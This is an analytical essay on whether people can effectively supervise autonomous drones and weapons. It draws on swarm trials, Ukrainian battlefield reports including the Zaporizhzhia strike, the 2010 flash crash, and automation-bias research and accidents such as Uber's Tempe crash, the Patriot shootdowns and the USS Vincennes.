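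*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, two trained commanders took shifts directing a swarm of ground and air robots at an Army site built to resemble a town. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and chose tactics such as surveying a building. Software then picked suitable robots, planned their routes and replaced any with low batteries. Body sensors and a model of visual demand produced 12,181 estimates of the commanders' workload, of which 3.2% were in the overload range. The commanders completed their missions.

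The trial made target recognition much easier than it would be in war by using printed tags, which the robots' cameras could easily read, to represent civilians, enemies and explosives. The results show that one person can direct 100 robots, but because of the tags they do not show whether that person could also judge what the robots found.

"One person" also leaves out support staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another swarm developed for the same DARPA programme, run by a team with five roles. A commander followed the situation, an operator gave the swarm its tactics, an engineer dealt with faults, and a field officer and support crew launched, recovered and maintained the vehicles.

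In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing work two simulated hour-long shifts, one with about 30 drones in the air and one with an average of about 76. The drones made deliveries on their own while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather. Workload did not differ significantly between the shifts and mostly stayed in the normal range. The pilots made 22% fewer clicks and other interactions with the larger fleet.

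The researchers concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That claim is too strong for a study of six people who all supervised the larger fleet second, after practising. Some pilots were slow to notice when a weather report changed to conditions that required them to pause flights, and a few had apparently still not paused them five minutes later. This may be unrelated to fleet size, but it shows that pilots with a normal workload can miss an important change.

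Wing's results are consistent with the fan-out formula. If each drone can go 20 minutes without help and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 121. The formula is less useful for bad weather, which affects every drone at once. A pilot who can pause the whole fleet with one command needs about as long for 76 drones as for one. If each drone needed a separate 10-second decision, the last of the 76 would wait more than 12 minutes.

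A sudden change in the number of drones can also affect supervision. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that had disappeared. Changing the number by two or four between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The task tests how well people can keep track of many moving objects, which software could largely do for them. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the drones' behaviour.

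### What better displays and alerts can shorten

Alerts mainly reduce the time a supervisor takes to notice that something needs attention. In the driving studies, adding sound to a visual request saved about 1.4 seconds. Against a missile flying at 900 metres per second, that gives a supervisor as much extra time as detecting it 1.3 km farther away. The Wing pilots who missed a change in a line of text might have noticed it minutes sooner with an audible alert.

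Displays and decision aids can help a supervisor understand a situation and decide faster, but they can also take up attention. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, one version of the software highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes. Operators using it solved individual problems faster than those with only a table or a timeline, but they spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that other problems queued up or went unnoticed. Checking a recommendation properly also reduces the time it saves, but skipping the check risks automation bias.

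Some delays remain however good the display is. A signal takes time to travel to a satellite and back, and an aircraft takes time to turn. If an unidentified aircraft has not answered a radio call, the operator must wait for the answer or decide without it. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, point out that vehicles will improve greatly, while their supervisors will have the same limits on attention and memory and will still solve difficult problems slowly, one at a time. They note that earlier attempts to have one operator control several Predators had limited success.

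Designers can give supervisors more time or ask less of them in the time they have. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers enough time, for example with sensors that detect hazards farther ahead, rather than trying to make them react faster. *GURU* (2026) proposes that people supervising teams of drones set the goals and limits, authorise certain actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft make the time-critical decisions about movement and coordination. Supervisors then have fewer routine decisions to make, but they still have only seconds to understand an exception that arises suddenly.

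## Why military users remove the human link: jamming, numbers and speed

An enemy can jam the link and prevent a supervisor from stepping in, even when there are minutes to spare. In Ukraine, jamming has been a more common problem than a lack of time. Armed forces give two other reasons for letting drones act without a person: they have more drones than pilots, and people react too slowly. Each of these problems has several possible solutions, most of which still leave a person to choose the target.

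### From manual piloting to terminal guidance

The typical attack drone of the war is a small quadcopter that carries explosives. Soldiers call it an FPV (first-person view) drone because the pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. The pilot flies it into the target and needs a working link until impact.

The link is usually at its worst just before the drone reaches its target. A radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal arrives 400 times stronger. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. A pilot can therefore fly for ten minutes without difficulty and lose control in the last few seconds.

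Terminal guidance covers those seconds. The pilot selects a target on the screen, the software locks onto it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack once the link has gone. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes how such drones spread along the front during 2025. Russia uses the technique too. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, quotes an analyst who compares the vision system on one Russian strike drone to a self-guiding warhead. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), guiding drones in this last stage of an attack was still the only large-scale use of machine vision by either side in August 2026.

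The best-known figures on the effectiveness of terminal guidance come from a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank. She put the success rate of manually flown drones at 10–20% and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70–80%. She also wrote that with autonomous navigation, crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This reduction nearly follows from the success rates. At a 15% success rate, a crew needs 1/0.15, or about seven drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3.

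Bondar drew on interviews in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison. The size of the gain also depends on the success rate it is measured against. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% succeeded. A 75% success rate is two to four times as high as that, whereas Bondar's own figures imply an increase of about five times.

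Another uncertainty is which flights count. Terminal guidance can only help a drone that gets close enough to lock on:

success rate = share that get within range × share of those that then hit

If a third of all drones break down, get lost or are jammed earlier in the flight, the overall success rate cannot exceed 67%, however good the guidance is. A figure of 70–80% therefore means that either fewer drones fail on the way or the count leaves those failures out. Crews may also save the more expensive guided drones for clear targets in good weather, which would raise the figure. Terminal guidance probably still improves the success rate a lot, because it addresses a common failure, losing the link at the end of the flight.

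### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming and leaves the pilot in full control. As it flies, the drone unspools a fibre thinner than fishing line that carries both video and commands. Because the drone uses no radio signals, there is no link to jam and radio detectors cannot find it. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel through 20 km of fibre, so the delay is negligible. The pilot sees a sharp picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment if a civilian appears.

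Russia began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. In early 2025, Russian pilots used them to attack the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. This was one of the most damaging drone campaigns of the war up to then, and it depended on people steering each drone all the way to its target.

The cable's spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to batteries or explosives, and it makes the drone slower and less agile. The fibre can snag or break, and the enemy can sometimes follow it back toward the pilots. Most versions have reached 10 to 20 km, and some considerably farther, so a cable is little help to a drone that has to fly 100 km. But along most of the front, jamming forces commanders to choose between a cable and more autonomy, and many have chosen the cable.

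### Too many drones for the pilots

A cable doesn't save labour, because each drone still needs its own pilot, just as a radio-controlled drone does. Resilience Media reports that lone operators still fly most of Ukraine's FPV drones one at a time, and argues that only shared software can raise the number of flights from dozens a day to hundreds without exhausting the operators.

How much labour software saves depends on which part of the job it takes over. If an attack flight lasts 15 minutes, a pilot who steers throughout can carry out four attacks an hour. If software does the flying and the operator spends 30 seconds per drone looking at the picture and approving or refusing the attack, the same person could handle up to 120 an hour. Performance has been found to fall when operators are busy more than 70% of the time, and staying within that limit reduces the figure to 84. Nearly all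 the saving comes from automating the flying, and few units could launch 84 drones an hour per operator anyway.

Auterion, a drone software company, demonstrated this division of work in Florida. According to the company's account in Defense and Munitions, one operator assigned three targets and authorised the attacks, while software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance. In some Ukrainian units, a person similarly chooses the target, and a small group of drones automatically determines which of them attacks first.

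Human approval becomes a bottleneck when many drones reach their targets together. If ten arrive at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the last drone waits four and a half minutes. It can circle if it has enough battery and nobody shoots it down, and commanders can stagger the launches. Under heavy jamming, though, the operator may not be able to send an approval at all.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

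On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that the drone had been operating without any human control when it attacked.

The drone was a Molniya, which resembles a small model aeroplane. According to Meduza's summary of the evidence, it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Inside them, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted contents included terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed which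 kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

From this, the investigators worked out how an attack probably runs. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As it gets close, the software looks for a kind of object it has learned to recognise, in this case propane tanks, and steers toward one. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone that killed the three people never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building next to the station.

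The evidence for this account varies in strength. The deaths are well documented. Times reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The rest comes from Ukrainian officials, military experts and forensic investigators, who work for one side in the war. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that Russia has not acknowledged the attack. The Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the claim about that drone relies partly on its resemblance to the others.

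The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off, but it doesn't show that software selected the target, because a drone following a stored route to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The computer doesn't settle the question, since Russia also uses the same model for terminal guidance. The crucial evidence is the target-recognition code, and the published description comes from the Ukrainian side. The account is probably right, because the code, the cameras and the silent radios are all consistent with it. But in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) writes only that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

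People still made important decisions before the launch. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, which argues for new international rules, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. They also chose a petrol station in a city, where even a direct hit on the propane tanks could have killed people. The drone crashed because it failed to avoid a building, which a human pilot might also have hit. The software apparently didn't mistake a person for a tank. Without a link, however, the operators had no chance to see the people nearby and abort.

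### Tests near Bakhmut, in Crimea and in Sweden

Ukraine may have been the first to use such a weapon. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. According to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no video feed or other link after launch, and that "everything it sees will be killed". His company has not repeated the trial.

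The only source for this account is a man who sells drones. The drones sent back no pictures, so the number of dead must come from some other observation, perhaps by a surveillance drone. Without that observation, nobody could know whether the drones had attacked soldiers who were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender.

Ukraine's recently dismissed defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that the country had also tested target-selecting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from these tests, while Yildirim reports only that there were no civilian casualties.

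The best-documented test of this kind took place on a range at Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026, but did not attract wider attention until September. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechRadar article, describes a small drone that spotted several objects in the snow, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and started it. A pilot had a working link throughout but did not step in. The TechRadar article, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn.

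Scaleout, the software's maker, gives a more dramatic account in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The paper describes a drone with no network connection "deep in the Swedish arctic", although Karlskoga is some 800 km south of the Arctic Circle. It also names a different drone and different kinds of target, so the two accounts may describe different flights. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog caused problems for its detection software. The test is good evidence that a small drone can choose among a few vehicles in a prepared area, but weak evidence that it could do so on a battlefield with decoys, wrecks and civilians.

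| Case | What people set beforehand | What the software reportedly chose | Could a person step in? | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | An area | Every target it found there | No | The drone maker |
| Karlskoga, January 2026 | A map, limits and priorities | The most valuable of several objects | Yes | The software maker and press reports |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station and a category of target | Propane tanks at the station | No | Ukrainian officials and investigators |

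Which case of autonomous attack came first depends on the definition. InternetUA points out that the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish whether they had killed anyone that way. A computer costing a few hundred dollars can now look for ordinary objects such as trucks and fuel tanks, which, unlike radar transmitters, are often not military.

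### The argument from competition

Some officials think that an army will have to remove people from these decisions whether it wants to or not. RazomUA, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes Fedorov as saying that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and will protect the countries that have them. Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, describes a worldwide race to build them. The argument behind the race runs as follows:

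1. The side that acts faster wins.
2. Human approval is the slowest step in an attack.
3. An opponent will stop waiting for approval.
4. Each side must therefore stop waiting too.

Speed decides some engagements. A ship that fires at an incoming missile five seconds too late will be hit. But an attack on a bridge or a fuel tank can wait ten minutes, and wars also depend on production, supplies, terrain and the willingness to go on fighting. Ukraine already does heavy damage with drones that people mostly fly one by one. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* credits drones with about 95% of Russian losses along the front line. That figure comes from the Ukrainian side and may be too high, but even a much lower one would show that an army doesn't have to give up human control to make drones effective. One objection is that neither side has yet fought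 an enemy with thousands of autonomous drones, so the record cannot show what would happen then.

Human approval can be a small part of the time an attack takes. Suppose a surveillance drone spots a truck. Analysts take ten minutes to identify it and make sure that it isn't friendly, and a crew needs three minutes to prepare an attack drone. The drone then flies 8 km at 25 metres per second, which takes 5 minutes and 20 seconds, and an operator spends 20 seconds approving the attack. Removing the approval would save less than 2% of the total of 18 minutes and 40 seconds. Faster identification would save far more, and so would basing the drones closer to the front. Approval takes up a large part of the available time mainly in defence against incoming missiles and drones.

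In the known attacks, jamming, or the expectation of it, explains the lack of a human better than a need for speed does. Kokhanovskyy's drones near Bakhmut attacked people on the ground without human approval, and the petrol station attacked in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed target. The drones had no link in either attack. Seconds matter far more for Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, yet Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it keeps a person at the last step, at least "for now".

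Jamming can stop a person's approval from reaching a drone, which suggests a stronger argument for removing the human link than the slowness of approval does. But a person can often choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area, or control it through a cable. Neither works when the target is far away and nobody can see it before launch, such as a mobile missile launcher deep behind the front. The military case for letting software choose targets is strongest for attacks of this kind.

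There is evidence for the claim that an opponent will drop human approval. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. In September, Anthropic said it had stopped Russian developers from using its Claude models to write and test software for a fully autonomous attack swarm (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). The swarm project is evidence of intent, but not of a working weapon. Both sides are experimenting with autonomous drones, but neither is known to use them routinely. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. She worries that the incentives to use them will override human judgements about proportionate force and civilians.

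Even if an opponent has removed the human check, doing the same is worthwhile only if the extra hits outweigh the extra errors. Suppose software finds 100 possible targets, of which 90 are real. A human check rejects nine of the ten false ones, but the delay lets nine real targets escape. The army then hits 81 real targets and one false one. Without the check it hits 90 real targets and ten false ones, which is nine more hits and nine more mistakes. That exchange may be worthwhile if a mistake means a cheap drone wasted on a wreck, but it is much harder to justify if some of the mistakes kill the army's own soldiers or a family in a car.

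Errors can also help the enemy. The drones that failed to explode in Zaporizhzhia gave Ukraine intact computers with readable code. An army that sends drones to kill everything in an area also has to keep its own troops out of it. Competition makes such errors more likely because it creates pressure to deploy AI systems before testing them adequately, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns.

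Finally, "must" can mean that each side may gain by dropping human approval whatever the other does. If both drop it, their advantages cancel out but the errors remain, so both are worse off than if neither had. This is a reason to agree on limits, but compliance would be hard to check. A drone that waited for approval looks the same from outside as one that didn't, and investigators in Zaporizhzhia needed the wreckage to tell the difference.

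### The 2010 crash and the idea of a "flash war"

When both sides use systems that react faster than people, the systems may also react to each other in ways neither side intended. The standard example is from the American stock market.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price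 fell by over 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 pm the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The disorder had spread to individual shares, some of which briefly sold for a cent, but most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

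People still dispute the causes. The exchange objected to the regulators' emphasis on one large seller, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. But the programs could amplify the fall without anyone intending a crash, and a pause too short for a person to do anything useful interrupted it.

Paul Scharre argues in *Army of None* (2018) that something similar, which he calls a "flash war", could happen between armed forces. Two rival navies, for example, might patrol the same strait with unmanned boats. One side has programmed its boats to fire a warning shot at anything that comes within 500 metres, and the other has programmed its own to return fire. Each rule may seem reasonable by itself, but neither navy can test the two together because both keep their rules secret. If a faulty position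 estimate brings one boat too close, the boats may be sinking each other before an officer on either side knows why.

The analogy with trading is limited because a program can trade thousands of times a second at almost no cost, whereas weapons have to travel and run out. A drone flying at 40 metres per second takes more than four minutes to cover 10 km, which gives commanders some time to find out what is happening. A very fast exchange is therefore most plausible between weapons already close together, between missile systems, or in cyberattacks. Political leaders also normally have to give further orders before a skirmish becomes a war, though they may do so in anger and with poor information. No flash war is known to have happened, so the case for the danger rests on reasoning and on examples from other fields.

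In other ways, the comparison makes the danger look too small. A death cannot be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The 2010 pause also worked because everyone trading that contract used one exchange, which could stop them all at once. Opposing armed forces have no such common authority. Each can limit its own weapons in advance, for instance by capping how many shots they may fire before a person has to approve more. But a commander cannot pause drones like those in Zaporizhzhia after launch, because they have no antenna to receive the order.

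## When a person supervises but does not control

A supervisor can have a working link and plenty of time and still not control a drone. The supervisor may have stopped watching and miss the aircraft leaving its route. One who is watching may have lost track of what the aircraft is doing and why. Even one who understands what it is doing may accept the software's classification of a target, such as "hostile vehicle", without checking it. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, an alarm regains the attention of a supervisor who has looked away, but a false alarm misleads one who accepts whatever the system reports.

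### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used examples mainly from industrial plants to explain how automation itself produces such failures. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which are mostly rare and difficult. The operator also loses the practice those tasks demand. Someone who controls a process by hand every day can move it smoothly to a new setting, while someone who has only watched for months tends to overshoot and make it swing back and forth. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

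Knowledge of the current situation takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over within seconds has no time to prepare this way.

Good automation can also hide a fault, because a controller that compensates for a growing problem keeps the readings normal until it reaches its limit. On-board adaptation probably has this effect in drones too, since a controller that corrects for a chipped propeller also removes the wobble that would have warned the pilot.

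Bainbridge thought that monitoring a computer could be "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This describes air defence better than some other tasks, because air defence software may combine readings from several radars in a few seconds. It overstates the difficulty of checking whether a picture shows a truck, which a person can often confirm at a glance, however many calculations the software needed.

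Her paper is an argument with few measurements, and most of the evidence for it comes from later experiments and accidents.

### Looking away

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people who searched pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

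An automated aid adds to the problem because people rely on it to do the monitoring. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events but failed to announce six of them. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, even though they knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18.

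The students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7. An owner who looks only at average performance would keep the aid, and might not notice that people missed about four in ten of the events it failed to announce.

The best-documented accident of this kind happened on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as a supervisor, responsible for watching the road and taking over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

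| Time before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 s | Drove normally | Looked down |
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 s | Labelled her a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 s | Labelled her "other" and planned a path around her | Kept looking down |
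| 1.2 s | Placed a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause before any braking | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and began to slow the car | Took the wheel 0.02 s before impact |

The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and was some 110 metres away when the software first detected her. With hard braking at 7 m/s², it needed 28 metres to stop. But Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along a lane while she was steadily crossing the road.

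Those 28 metres correspond to 1.4 seconds of driving. By the time Vasquez looked up, even instant full braking could not have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg.

Uber had added the one-second pause so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. It relied on the driver to act during the pause, but the driver was relying on the software. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations that Volvo simulated for the investigation.

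The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another device. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

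### Losing track

A supervisor can keep watching the screen and still lose situation awareness. Researchers usually divide this awareness into perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what will happen next. A drone supervisor might correctly read the battery level, the wind and the distance from home without realizing that together they mean the drone can no longer get back.

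Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants chose routes in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, software that gives advice from stored rules. Some made every decision themselves, some received recommendations, and at the highest level of automation the software decided alone. Then the software failed and everyone had to continue without it.

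People who had left more to the software took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the switch from working out a problem to watching an answer appear. Similarly, a car passenger may see every junction on the way and still be unable to drive the route alone.

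The experiment used a simple laboratory task, so the effect may be larger or smaller at a control station. But its direction is consistent with much later work. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley oversaw as the service's chief scientist, drew on about four decades of research and experience. It lists reduced situation awareness as a persistent problem of automation, and adds that decision aids often make people slower without making them as accurate as the designers hoped.

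### Accepting the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. The opposite error is to reject correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these over-reliance and under-reliance, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, how often people follow a machine is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately unless one also knows how often the machine was right.

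In Skitka's first experiment, the aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of them on average, and 23% followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors, so feeling that checking was no longer their job may matter more than overrating the machine.

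*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in an academic journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on the subject that used a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each picture belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

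Participants switched in 23% of the cases in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them careful.

The pattern is believable, but switching is a poor measure of bias because it also includes changing a wrong answer on good advice. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. People who do barely better than guessing have good reason to take advice. The results are therefore better evidence of how novices respond to a recommendation than of how trained operators do.

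Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This suggests that military education helps, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that training was the cause. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and none was yet working as an officer.

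The best recent evidence on experts working under time pressure comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed an incorrect AI estimate. In 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to fix a mistake.

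Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 occurring under the countdown and 19 without it. The final answers were off by 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could be chance. The finding that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure is more reliable. The 7% figure may be somewhat too high, because an expert who judges the same image twice will sometimes cross the threshold without any advice.

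Expertise seems to protect people only partly from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI suggested a wrong label, experienced tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and lay people 76%. Supervisors may also become less vigilant as a system proves useful. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 14 specialists, reports that people who oversee useful AI agents come to review their output less critically.

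### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with errors in automated identification and worsened through a habit of defaulting to automatic settings. The two cases went wrong in different ways.

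On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A British military inquiry reconstructed what followed:

1. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile, and the descending aircraft met them.
2. The battery sent an electronic challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification mode.
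3. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to units with a wider picture of the air traffic.
4. The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died. The inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. It also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, if the crew had waited.

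Ten days later, another battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, Patriot units were by then keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was still in automatic firing mode, so it launched at once without an order to fire. As in the first case, the crew had accepted a false track, but they also no longer knew what their own system would do next.

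A crew should have doubted such alarms, because real targets were rare. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

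Automation bias explains only part of this. The crew that shot down the Tornado did check, by sending the challenge, and the lack of a reply was consistent with a missile. They had few other sources to consult and would have died if the missile had been real and they had not fired. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, blamed uncritical trust in the automation, but traced that trust to how the Army had trained and organised its crews.

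### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code.

The crew of the USS Vincennes believed that an Iranian F-14 was diving at them. The aircraft was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, which had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, and the ship was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One operator picked up a military transponder code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground. A crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it, apparently because he confused the time zones. Others then called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, while their own displays showed it climbing. The captain had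 less than four minutes between the first warning and the decision to fire. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress had led crew members to fit the data to the attack they expected.

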